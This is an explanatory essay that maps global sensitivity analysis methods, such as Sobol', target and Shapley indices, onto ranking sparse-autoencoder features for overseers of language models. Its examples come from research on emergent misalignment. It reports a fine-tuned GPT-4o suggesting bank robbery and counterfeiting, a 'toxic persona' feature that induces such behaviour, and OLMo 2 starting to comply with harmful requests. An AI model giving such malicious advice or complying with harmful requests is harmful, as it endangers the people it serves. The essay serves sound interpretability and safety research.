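# What global sensitivity analysis teaches about attributing model decisions to internal features

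## Sensitivity analysis and feature attribution: the background

Global sensitivity analysis studies how variation in a model's output divides among its inputs when all the inputs vary over their whole range. Hydrologists, engineers and economists use it on simulations that are too complicated to understand by reading the equations. Feature attribution is a younger practice with a similar aim. Researchers pick out internal features of a neural network, which are measurable parts of its computation that they take to represent something. They then give each feature an attribution score, a number for its share in, or effect on, some behaviour. The two practices have developed mostly separately, although they share much of their mathematics.

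A case from OpenAI shows why people want attribution scores. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o, which means they trained it further, on a small dataset of incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they gave it a prompt from someone who needed money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model malicious on unrelated topics too.

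To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues ranked 2.1 million internal features by how much each one's average activity had risen after training on bad advice. They amplified each of the top 1,000 in the well-behaved GPT-4o and found ten that made it malicious. The feature that controlled this behaviour most strongly, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, ranked only tenth by increase in activity.

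Two members of the same team, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), later tried another ranking in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They took a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. They scored each feature by an estimate of how much it had raised the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the acceptable one. Features associated with words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent" ranked near the top. The top 100 features included more that could change the model's behaviour than the 100 whose activity had risen most. The top-ranked feature was also the most powerful. Amplifying it in a separate, well-behaved model produced a 53% increase in misalignment.

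An investigator with such a list may have to report to an overseer, meaning anyone who uses evidence about a model to decide whether it is safe to train further, deploy or trust. Features far down the list may still matter. An ordering by rise in activity puts features whose activity fell at the bottom, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that amplifying several of the bottom 1,000 could restore good behaviour. Whether the list shows that the top feature caused the harmful answer, or that suppressing it will repair the model, depends on what exactly the score measures. Sensitivity analysts have had to be precise about that for much longer than interpretability researchers have.

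### Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty analysis

*The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, 2020) uses the broadest definition of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a system's inputs relate to and influence its outputs. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) defines it more narrowly, as apportioning the uncertainty in a model's output to the different sources of uncertainty in its input. The paper distinguishes this from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the output is.

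An uncertainty analysis of a flood model might show that the river will peak between three and five metres. A sensitivity analysis of the same model might attribute most of that two-metre spread to the rainfall forecast and very little to the soil data. Ideally the uncertainty analysis comes first, because modellers need to estimate the spread before they can divide it among the inputs. But modellers often confuse the two. Saltelli and colleagues point out that economists commonly write "sensitivity analysis" when they mean a check on how robust a prediction is, which is uncertainty analysis.

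The distinction applies fairly directly to language models. Wang and colleagues measured misalignment by having a second model grade answers to 44 test prompts. A misalignment rate from such a test describes how the output varies and how bad it gets, so it serves as an uncertainty analysis. Ranking the features goes further by tracing that variation to something inside the model.

### The first-order index and the total index

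Sensitivity analysts write the model as a function

$$Y = f(X_1, \dots, X_d)$$

where $X_1$ to $X_d$ are the inputs and $Y$ is a single number that the analyst cares about. They also choose a probability distribution over the inputs, which fixes the values each input can take and how often. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, note that global methods generally need this distribution. Local methods, which examine the model's response around one chosen point, do without it and give correspondingly narrower information. Once the inputs have a distribution, the output has one too, and its variance $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the quantity to divide up.

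The first-order index of an input is the share of output variance explained by knowing that input alone:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

For each value of $X_i$, we can average the output over all the other inputs. The numerator is large when this average varies widely as $X_i$ changes. The full ratio is also the fraction by which the output variance would shrink, on average, if we learned the true value of $X_i$, and this interpretation is often more useful.

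The total index approaches the matter from the other end. It is the share of output variance that remains, on average, when every other input is known:

$$T_i = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the inputs except $X_i$. When those inputs are fixed, any remaining spread in the output must come from $X_i$.

For example, let $Y = 2X_1 + X_2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$. Multiplying a variable by 2 multiplies its variance by 4, so $\mathrm{Var}(Y) = 4\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 5\sigma^2$. Holding $X_1$ fixed and averaging over $X_2$ gives $2X_1$ plus a constant, which has variance $4\sigma^2$, so $S_1 = 4/5 = 0.8$. The same steps give $S_2 = 0.2$. Knowing $X_2$ leaves a variance of $4\sigma^2$, all from $X_1$, so the total index $T_1$ is also $0.8$. Likewise, $T_2 = 0.2$.

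The two indices agree here because the effects of the inputs add. If the effect of $X_1$ depended on the value of $X_2$, which is called an interaction, the total index would exceed the first-order index. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) measures an input's interactions by the gap between the two. Analysts who want shares that always add up to one can use the Shapley effect. The result depends on the chosen distribution as much as on the function. If $X_1$ had only a quarter of the variance of $X_2$, each input would account for half of the output variance, even though the equation for $Y$ had not changed.

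Real applications are similar but have more inputs. Francom and Nachtsheim analyse a model of how metals bear load with ten uncertain parameters. One parameter alone explains about 70% of the variation in predicted stress, two others explain roughly 10% and 5%, and two explain none. An engineer who wants a more precise prediction then knows which parameter to measure better.

The method goes back to the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), he proved a theorem for splitting a function into terms for single inputs and for groups of inputs, and proposed estimating the sensitivity to any group by random sampling. Homma and Saltelli added the total index a few years later, and people now call the whole family Sobol' indices.

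### What there is to measure inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position every layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the layers communicate through the residual stream: a running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its contribution. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, write one layer as two additions,

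$$\tilde{r} = r + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(r)), \qquad r' = \tilde{r} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(\tilde{r}))$$

where $r$ is the residual stream on entering the layer and $r'$ on leaving it. The attention block (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately, and LN is a rescaling step. After the last layer the network converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Since the contributions add, a researcher can alter one of them, leave the rest of the sum alone, and let the later layers run on the altered vector.

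The most obvious internal features are neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, but many researchers suspect that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The second is that they represent more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If both are right, a single neuron will often carry a mixture of concepts.

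A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for recovering the separate directions. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations $x$ of the first as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active direction $i$ is at that token. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so most of the $f_i(x)$ are zero at any token. Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million entries, and on average fewer than 300 latents were active at once. One latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. The 2.1 million features in the GPT-4o case were latents of this kind.

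A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one concept from the activations. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a practical use. During a late stage of training, the open model OLMo 2 7B began complying with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. Researchers used probes to find the training examples responsible, removed them and retrained the model, and the behaviour dropped significantly. Still, an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information about a concept, which the network may not use.

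Researchers learn how a model uses a feature by intervening on it. In ablation, they replace the feature's activation with a reference value, such as zero, an average, or its value on a different prompt, and observe what changes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing based their score on how much less probable the harmful answer would become if a latent's activation were replaced with its average. Running the network once for each of the two million latents would have taken too much compute, so they estimated the change from a gradient.

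Steering adds or subtracts a feature's direction while the model runs. Wang and colleagues added a multiple of the latent's direction at every token, keeping the strength low enough that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies steering in both directions to smaller open models, amplifying features in aligned models to see whether misalignment appears and suppressing them in misaligned ones to see whether it recedes. Ablating a feature tests whether the behaviour depended on it at its actual level, while amplifying it tests whether the feature could produce the behaviour, possibly at a level the network would never reach by itself.

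Each of these interventions needs a single-number outcome to compare, called the behaviour score. For short factual answers, the score is usually a logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Guo and colleagues use it on prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", where the small model GPT-2 should continue with "Yahoo". For free text, such as the advice on getting money quickly, the score is a judge's rating.

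### Matching the two vocabularies

With these pieces the correspondence is easy to set out.

| Sensitivity analysis | Feature attribution |
|---|---|
| Model $f$ | The part of the network between the measured features and the output |
| Input $X_i$ | The activation of one internal feature |
| Distribution over the inputs | The set of prompts, together with the replacement values in an ablation |
| Output $Y$ | The behaviour score |
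| Changing an input | Ablation or steering |
| Sensitivity index | Attribution score |

The table has no separate row for probes because a probe is mostly used to define a feature. It supplies a direction whose activation can then take the place of an $X_i$.

Guo and colleagues carry out the translation almost literally. They divide GPT-2 small into 24 blocks, one attention block and one MLP for each of its 12 layers, and treat each block's output as an input to the sensitivity analysis. For each block, they replace its output with the one it produced on a similar prompt and record the squared change in the logit difference. They average this over 500 pairs of prompts and divide by twice the variance of the logit difference, which is a standard way to compute the total index. The 2 is needed because, if everything except $X_i$ stays fixed and $X_i$ takes two independent values, the two outputs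 are independent draws from the same distribution, and their expected squared difference is twice that distribution's variance. So half the average squared change equals $E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})]$, the numerator of $T_i$.

Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* that interpreting machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis. They show that machine-learning researchers have redeveloped tools that sensitivity analysts already had, including the decomposition behind Sobol' indices. They also find ablation analysis, a machine-learning procedure, strikingly similar to older methods that change one factor at a time. They make a formal case as well, describing the whole machine-learning process as a chain of functions in which any variable factor can count as an input to analyse.

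Their examples mostly concern the data that goes into a model and its training settings, and only briefly cover ablating parts of a network. But the chain extends easily to a model's internals. If we split a language model at one layer, an earlier function $h$ maps the prompt to feature activations and a later function $g$ maps those activations to a behaviour score, so that $Y = g(h(\text{prompt}))$. Attributing the behaviour to features is then a sensitivity analysis of $g$.

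This provides a shared language, with definitions precise enough to argue about. Scholbeck and colleagues complain that machine learning has no definition of a ground-truth feature importance, so scores from different methods often cannot be compared, whereas sensitivity analysts first state a purpose and then choose an index to suit it. But an index may not keep its meaning when applied to $g$, because the indices rely on assumptions about the inputs.

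### How internal features differ from ordinary inputs

The analyst of the metal model can set each of the ten parameters separately, but in normal use the function $h$ computes all of a language model's activations from the same prompt. The activations therefore vary together. For example, a prompt about fraud will tend to activate latents for money, law and deception at once. Knowing one activation gives information about the others, whereas the worked example above relied on independent inputs. An investigator can force independence by overwriting one activation and leaving the rest, but the network may then be running on a combination that no prompt would produce. Scholbeck and colleagues raise the same concern about ordinary machine-learning data, where a model's predictions may not reflect anything real in regions with little training data. Guo and colleagues bound the gap between the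 index they measure and an ideal Sobol' index, and their bound includes a separate error term for how far the activations are from independent.

The list of inputs is also less certain when the inputs are latents. The metal model's ten parameters come from its equations, but a list of latents comes from a training run, and another run can produce a different list. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in their largest dictionary and, in their smallest, a latent for popular tourist attractions that responds to the bridge among many others. An answer about the bridge could be attributed to either latent, depending on which dictionary the investigator used. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries reconstructed at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% is outside the list and cannot be attributed to any latent. About 65% of the latents in the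 largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

A study with ten inputs can carefully examine every input and many of the pairs, but SAEs for small open models have around 131,000 latents per layer, and the one for GPT-4o has 2.1 million. Investigators therefore screen the latents first with a score that takes little compute and test only those that pass, as both OpenAI teams did. Because this score determines which features investigators examine, it is important to know what it measures.

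## What question a ranking of features answers

An engineer deciding which parameter to measure again needs a different ranking from an engineer deciding which parameters to leave out of the model. Sensitivity analysts call these purposes "settings". *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) describes four: factor prioritisation, factor fixing, variance cutting and factor mapping (a "factor" is an input). Each corresponds to something an overseer may want to know about a model's features.

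### The four settings

Factor prioritisation means finding the input whose true value, once known, would most reduce the uncertainty in the output. When the inputs are independent, this is the input with the largest first-order index. An investigator can already read a language model's activations exactly, so the nearest equivalent is finding the feature that would best predict the behaviour score if we could read only one feature on each prompt. That feature is a sensible one to study first, and perhaps to monitor.

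Factor fixing means finding inputs that the analyst can hold constant without noticeably changing the output. It requires the total index, because a first-order index of zero shows only that an input has no effect when averaged over the others. The input may still have large effects in combination with them, which a total index of zero would rule out. An overseer deciding which features to ignore faces the same problem.

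Variance cutting asks which inputs to fix together so that the output variance falls to some target. The relevant quantity is the closed index of a group of inputs $A$,

$$S_A^{\mathrm{clo}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_A])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

which is the share of variance explained by knowing the whole group, including any interactions among its members. Fixing the group leaves a share of $1 - S_A^{\mathrm{clo}}$ on average. The overseer's version is which features to hold down so that a behaviour stays below a bound.

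Factor mapping is used to find which inputs are most responsible for putting the output in a particular region, such as the dangerous values. An overseer would ask which features contribute to the behaviour when it occurs. Iooss and Prieur match the ordinary Sobol' indices to prioritisation, fixing and variance cutting, but not to mapping.

| Setting | Overseer's question | Index, if inputs are independent |
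|---|---|---|
| Factor prioritisation | Which feature should we study first? | First-order index |
| Factor fixing | Which features can we ignore? | Total index |
| Variance cutting | Which features must we hold down? | Closed index of a group |
| Factor mapping | Which features are at work when the behaviour occurs? | None of the ordinary indices |

The Shapley effect is popular but suits only some of these purposes. With independent inputs it lies between the first-order and total indices, because it gives each input its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction that input takes part in. Iooss and Prieur conclude that a Shapley effect near zero is a good reason to fix an input. They do not recommend it for variance cutting or for prioritisation, in the latter case because it mixes an input's own effect with its interactions. Correlation between inputs makes all these uses of the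 indices less reliable, because fixing one input then shifts the others.

A standard test function shows how much the choice of setting can matter. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, analyse

$$Y = \sin X_1 + 5 \sin^2 X_2 + 0.1\, X_3^4 \sin X_1$$

with three independent inputs, each uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
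|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| $X_2$ | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0.31 |

$X_3$ has a first-order index of zero because it acts only by multiplying $\sin X_1$, which averages to zero. An analyst who used first-order indices to decide which inputs to ignore would discard $X_3$, although it is involved in 31% of the variance, slightly more than $X_2$. Choosing inputs by first-order index also fails if we want to bring the variance below 30% of its original value by fixing two inputs. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have the highest first-order indices, but fixing them leaves 31% of the variance, while fixing $X_1$ and $X_3$ leaves 29%.

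Those percentages are averages over the values at which we might fix the inputs, and the choice of value can matter more than the choice of input. Fixing $X_1$ alone leaves 60% of the variance on average. Fixing it at 0 leaves only 29%, because the terms containing $\sin X_1$ vanish and $X_3$ no longer has any effect. Fixing it at $\pi/2$ leaves 91%. An overseer who suppresses a feature sets it to one particular value, so the average may describe the result badly. A more basic problem is that cutting variance doesn't bound how often the behaviour occurs or how bad it gets, which is what overseers want to do. Variance measures spread, so a model that gave harmful advice every time would have no variance in harmfulness.

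### Rare behaviour

An input's contribution to the output's variance differs most from its contribution to dangerous behaviour when that behaviour is rare. Let $Y = X_1 + X_2$, where the inputs are independent. $X_1$ follows a standard normal distribution, and $X_2$ equals 10 with probability 0.001 and is otherwise 0. Suppose $Y > 6$ counts as a failure.

The variance of $X_1$ is 1 and the variance of $X_2$ is $10^2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.1$, so $\mathrm{Var}(Y) \approx 1.1$. $X_1$ explains about 91% of the variance and $X_2$ about 9%. The effects add, so the total indices and Shapley effects are the same. But a standard normal variable exceeds 6 only about once in a billion draws. A spike in $X_2$ takes $Y$ above 6 unless $X_1$ is below $-4$. Failures occur about once in 1,000 draws, and all but about one in a million of them involve a spike.

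An overseer who trusted the variance ranking would hold $X_1$ at zero. The variance would fall by 91%, but the failure rate would stay at one in 1,000. Holding $X_2$ at zero instead would remove only 9% of the variance but cut the failure rate to one in a billion.

Sparse-autoencoder latents behave rather like $X_2$. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, the average latent was active on less than one token in 100,000. Analysts know about this weakness. *sensobol* (2021), which describes a software package for computing these indices, notes that variance may be a poor proxy for uncertainty when outputs are highly skewed or have several peaks.

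Target sensitivity analysis deals with this by changing the output. Raguet and Marrel define it as measuring the influence of the inputs, over their whole range, on whether the output falls in a critical domain. The simplest way to do this is to replace $Y$ with an indicator that equals 1 when $Y$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise, and then compute the usual indices. If failures have probability $p$, the indicator has variance $p(1-p)$, and the first-order target index is

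$$S_i^{\mathrm{target}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(P(Y > t \mid X_i)\right)}{p(1-p)}$$

The numerator is large when learning $X_i$ changes the probability of failure a lot. In the spike example, the target index is about 0.99997 for $X_2$ and about 0.000001 for $X_1$. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) gives the example of a river behind a dyke. Ordinary sensitivity analysis finds the inputs that influence the water level, while target analysis finds those that influence whether the river floods.

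Il Idrissi and colleagues also introduce target Shapley effects, which divide the variance of the indicator among the inputs. To compute an input's effect, an analyst adds the inputs to a group one at a time, records how much the group's closed target index rises when that input is added, and averages the rise over every possible order. The effects are never negative and always add up to one, even when the inputs are correlated. With two independent inputs, each input's effect is the average of its first-order and total target indices. In the spike example, $X_2$ accounts for more than 99.99% of the indicator's variance by this measure.

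Target indices need care because a threshold can create interactions that the original function lacks. Il Idrissi and colleagues analyse the sum of three independent standard normal inputs, which has no interactions. For the indicator of whether that sum exceeds a threshold, they find that the share belonging to the three inputs jointly grows as the threshold becomes more extreme. This makes sense because a very high sum usually requires several inputs to be high together. If a rare behaviour in a language model arises this way, every feature could have a small first-order target index even though the features jointly determine the outcome.

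Conditional sensitivity analysis, the other method that Raguet and Marrel define, measures what influences the output within the critical domain only. The two methods can give opposite rankings. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures* (Derennes, Morio and Simatos, 2019) gives an example in which $Y$ equals $X_1$ when $X_1$ is at most 3, and $X_1 + |X_2|$ when $X_1$ is above 3. Both inputs are normal with mean zero, $X_1$ with variance 1 and $X_2$ with variance 5, and failure means $Y > 3$. Only $X_1$ can cause a failure, but $X_2$ mostly determines how severe it is.

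They measure each kind of influence by a distance between probability distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their target index compares an input's distribution among failures with its usual distribution, and is 0.9987 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$. Their conditional index measures how much learning the input's value changes the distribution of $Y$ among failures, and is 0.08 for $X_1$ and 0.77 for $X_2$. The ranking also reverses in the spike example, because $X_2$ is almost always 10 among failures, so nearly all the variation in how far $Y$ exceeds 6 comes from $X_1$. An overseer needs the target ranking to prevent harmful advice, and the conditional ranking to find out why some harmful answers are much worse than others.

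Raguet and Marrel distinguish factor mapping from the closely related target analysis. Target analysis identifies the inputs that contribute most to a failure, while mapping, as they use the term, identifies which values of those inputs are responsible. Applied to a feature, target analysis shows whether it matters, and mapping shows how strongly it must be active before the behaviour appears. They trace the general approach to Spear and Hornberger, who in 1980 compared each input's cumulative distributions inside and outside the critical domain, using the largest gap between the two.

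### Estimation when failures are scarce

A random sample of 500 draws from the spike example would contain no spike about 61% of the time. The analyst would then estimate the influence of $X_2$ as exactly zero and could not detect the mistake from the sample.

The number of draws needed follows from a short calculation. If we estimate a small failure probability $p$ from $n$ independent runs, the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, state the same rule as $10^{r+2}$ runs for a failure probability of $10^{-r}$. At one failure in 1,000, that is 100,000 runs for the failure rate alone, and dividing responsibility among the inputs can take far more. The basic sampling method for target Shapley effects in Il Idrissi and colleagues needs

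$$N + d!\,(d-1)\,N_v N_p$$

runs, where $d$ is the number of inputs, $N$ is the sample for the failure rate, and $N_v$ and $N_p$ are the sizes of two nested samples. With ten inputs, $d!\,(d-1)$ is already about 33 million. They reduce the cost by using a random selection of orderings, at some loss of precision.

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. The analyst draws inputs from a density $g$ that favours failures instead of the true density $f$, and weights each draw by $f/g$:

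$$p = E_g\left[\mathbf{1}\{Y > t\}\,\frac{f(X)}{g(X)}\right]$$

In the spike example, we could draw spikes half the time. Each spike then gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, and about 100 runs give the 10% accuracy that previously took 100,000. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio, 2022) shows how to reuse such a sample to estimate target Shapley effects without running the model again. Choosing $g$ was easy here because we knew where the spikes were, but it is difficult for an investigator looking for unknown failures.

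Subset simulation, also called sequential Monte Carlo, needs less knowledge in advance. In the version that Derennes and colleagues use, the analyst draws a sample, keeps the runs with the highest outputs, and duplicates them to restore the sample to its original size. The analyst then makes small random changes to spread the copies out, rejecting any change that takes the output below the current cut-off. The analyst repeats these steps, raising the cut-off each time, until it passes the failure threshold. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach events with a probability of about one in 1,000. The analyst can then estimate both the target and the conditional indices from the resulting failures without running the model again.

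This works best when high outputs lead gradually towards failure. In the spike example, the early rounds mostly select high values of $X_1$, which bring the search no closer to a spike. A first sample of 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of containing no spikes, in which case the method depends on a random change to produce one.

Monteiro and colleagues show that a collection of failures is enough to compute a target index if the analyst also knows the failure rate and the ordinary distribution of the inputs. Their formula for any group of inputs $u$ is

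$$S_u^{\mathrm{target}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(E\left[\frac{f_{u \mid \mathrm{fail}}(X_u)}{f_u(X_u)} \,\middle|\, \mathrm{fail}\right] - 1\right)$$

where $f_u$ is the group's usual density and $f_{u \mid \mathrm{fail}}$ its density among failures. For $X_2$ in the spike example, probabilities take the place of densities. A value of 10 has probability 0.001 ordinarily and nearly 1 among failures, so the ratio is about 1,000 and the index is $(0.001/0.999) \times 999 = 1$. The distribution of $X_1$ is almost the same among failures as elsewhere, so its ratio is about 1 and its index about 0. Their method is meant for models with more than ten inputs, where earlier ones struggle. Its main weakness is that estimating the density of a large group is hard, and the analyst may not know how large the error is.

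### What a language model would need

The first requirement is a large enough sample of failures. If a model gives a certain kind of harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts, collecting 100 examples by plain sampling takes about a million prompts. Investigators often avoid this by working with a model that fails frequently, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did with their fine-tuned model. The features behind those failures may differ from those behind rare failures in a normal model.

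Importance sampling is possible in principle. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so an investigator who samples answers from a steered model can calculate how probable each answer was under the original model and weight it accordingly. But each weight is a product over all the tokens in the answer, so when answers are long, a few very large weights may dominate the estimate. Prompts are harder to weight because no formula gives the probability that a user will write a particular one. An investigator who knows how common certain topics are can weight prompts by topic instead, though this is cruder.

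Given enough failures, the formula from Monteiro and colleagues becomes very simple for a single latent that we treat as either active or inactive. If it is active in a fraction $a$ of all answers and a fraction $b$ of failures, its first-order target index is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{(b-a)^2}{a(1-a)}$$

Suppose that failures occur once in 1,000 answers, and that the latent is active in 80% of failures but only 1% of answers overall. Despite this apparently very strong association, the index is only about 0.06, because 92% of the answers in which the latent is active are harmless. The latent would therefore be a poor alarm. But if it causes the failures it accompanies, suppressing it could prevent up to 80% of all failures, so it is possibly a good target for intervention. Even among rare-event measures, then, the overseer has to decide what the ranking is for.

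The second requirement is a behaviour score that marks the failures reliably. Suppose a judge model catches every harmful answer but also flags 1% of harmless ones. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, only about 9% of the flagged answers are real failures, and a target analysis would mostly find the features that lead the judge to flag harmless answers. The judge's false-positive rate has to be well below the failure rate, or someone has to check the flagged answers before the analysis begins.

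### Whether a continuous score avoids the problem

An investigator might reply that none of this is necessary with a continuous score such as a logit difference, because every prompt then provides information about how close the model came to the harmful answer, and there is no need to wait for failures. Raguet and Marrel recognize the problem behind this reply. They point out that when failures are rare, an indicator turns most of the data into zeros and discards the information in the relative values of $Y$.

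But $Y$ in the spike example is continuous, and its variance ranking is still wrong for preventing failures. A continuous score helps only if the features that move it on ordinary prompts also push it over the threshold. This is true in some models, such as the linear example $Y = 2X_1 + X_2$ with normal inputs, where $X_1$ has both the larger variance index and the larger target index at every threshold. There is much less reason to expect the variance and target rankings to agree when inputs are nearly always zero, as most latents are.

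Raguet and Marrel propose a compromise, which is to replace the indicator with a weight that is 1 inside the critical domain and decays outside it as

$$w(y) = e^{-d(y)/s}$$

where $d(y)$ is the distance from the critical domain and $s$ controls the smoothing. Near misses then count for something, on the assumption that they resemble failures. In the spike example, with $s = 1$, which is close to the standard deviation of $Y$, the first-order index of $X_2$ is about 97%. With $s = 3$ it is only about 23%, because ordinary variation in $X_1$ dominates again. So smoothing can recover the right answer, but an investigator should check whether the ranking survives a change in $s$.

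The language model supplies a natural weight of this kind for a choice between two tokens. If the harmful and acceptable tokens share nearly all the probability, and $\Delta$ is the harmful logit minus the acceptable one, the probability of the harmful token is $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$. A feature that raises $\Delta$ from $-12$ to $-10$ raises this probability from about 0.000006 to 0.000045. The same increase from $-1$ to $1$ raises it from 27% to 73%. An attribution based on the logit difference counts the two changes equally, while one based on the probability gives far more weight to the second, which changes which token the model is likely to write.

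## Gradients and changes made one at a time

Ranking features requires a score for each one. The obvious way to compute it is to change that feature, hold everything else fixed and record the change in the behaviour score. When there are too many features for that, a gradient can estimate the result. Sensitivity analysts have long argued against changing one factor at a time, and they regard using a gradient as a version of the same practice. Saltelli and colleagues count a derivative at a single point as a one-at-a-time method even when the modeller computes it efficiently with the adjoint method, which is essentially backpropagation.

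### The case against one-at-a-time designs

In a one-at-a-time design, the modeller first runs the model with every input at its nominal value, then moves each input in turn to its minimum and its maximum while the others stay at their nominal values, recording the output each time. A model with ten inputs needs only 21 runs.

Saltelli and colleagues understand why modellers like to change one input at a time. If only one input moved, it must have caused any change in the output. Modellers also tend to trust their baseline and prefer to stay near it, and a model is less likely to crash when most of its inputs have familiar values. The econometrician Edward Leamer adds that varying all the inputs honestly may produce a wider range of outputs than whoever commissioned the study wants to see.

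The objection is geometric. Suppose each input has a range of length one, so that the possible combinations of three inputs fill a cube. Moving one input by up to ½ from the centre can reach the middle of a face but never a corner. All the points in the design therefore lie in the ball that just fits inside the cube. In three dimensions this ball fills about half of the cube, but in ten dimensions its share is

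$$\frac{\pi^5}{5!}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.0025$$

or about 0.25%. The design doesn't even cover the ball, only ten lines that cross at its centre.

Whether a result is wrong depends on whether the model behaves differently away from those ten lines. The volume alone does not prove a result wrong, since any finite sample leaves most of a ten-dimensional cube empty. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time designs for that case.

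They then checked how often modellers use such designs where they don't work. They searched a database for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, and found about 6,000. They took the twenty most cited from each of 19 subject areas, assuming that these represent at least average practice. They reviewed 324 papers and kept 280, discarding the rest mostly because they contained no relevant analysis.

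In 57 of the 280 papers, the researchers changed one factor at a time in a non-linear model. In another 125, either the method or the linearity of the model was unclear. The share of flawed papers is 20% if we count the unclear papers as sound, 37% if we leave them out, and 65% if we treat a lack of clarity as a flaw. The lowest figure is the safest to quote, and even that is high for highly cited work. Only about 7% of the papers had a clearly linear model.

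### Morris's repair

A cheap repair is to make the same kind of change from many different starting points. The statistician Max Morris proposed this in 1991. His method computes elementary effects,

$$EE_i(x) = \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta, \dots, x_d) - f(x)}{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is a fixed step, usually a large one. The analyst picks a random starting point and moves the inputs one after another, using each new point as the base for the next move. This gives one elementary effect per input for $d + 1$ runs. Repeating it from $r$ starting points takes $r(d+1)$ runs.

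Morris's method can work with few repetitions. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, mention a recommendation of between 4 and 10. They apply the method to a model of a river and a dyke with eight inputs, using five repetitions, which takes 45 runs. Three inputs, including the river's width, affected neither the overflow nor the cost, and they fixed those three before doing any analysis that required more runs. For a building-energy model with 12 inputs, *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) puts a variance-based analysis at 14,000 runs or more, about a hundred times as many as Morris's method needs.

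Morris summarised each input by the mean and the standard deviation of its elementary effects. The mean has a serious weakness, which the test function from the previous section shows well:

$$Y = \sin X_1 + 5\sin^2 X_2 + 0.1\,X_3^4 \sin X_1$$

If the steps are very small, the elementary effects are just the derivatives, and we can work out their averages exactly.

| Input | Mean effect | Mean absolute effect | Standard deviation | Total index |
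|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | 1.88 | 2.78 | 0.71 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 3.18 | 3.54 | 0.29 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 1.97 | 3.31 | 0.31 |

All three means are zero. The function has the same value at both ends of each input's range, so the upward slopes cancel the downward ones. An analyst who screened by the signed mean would discard every input.

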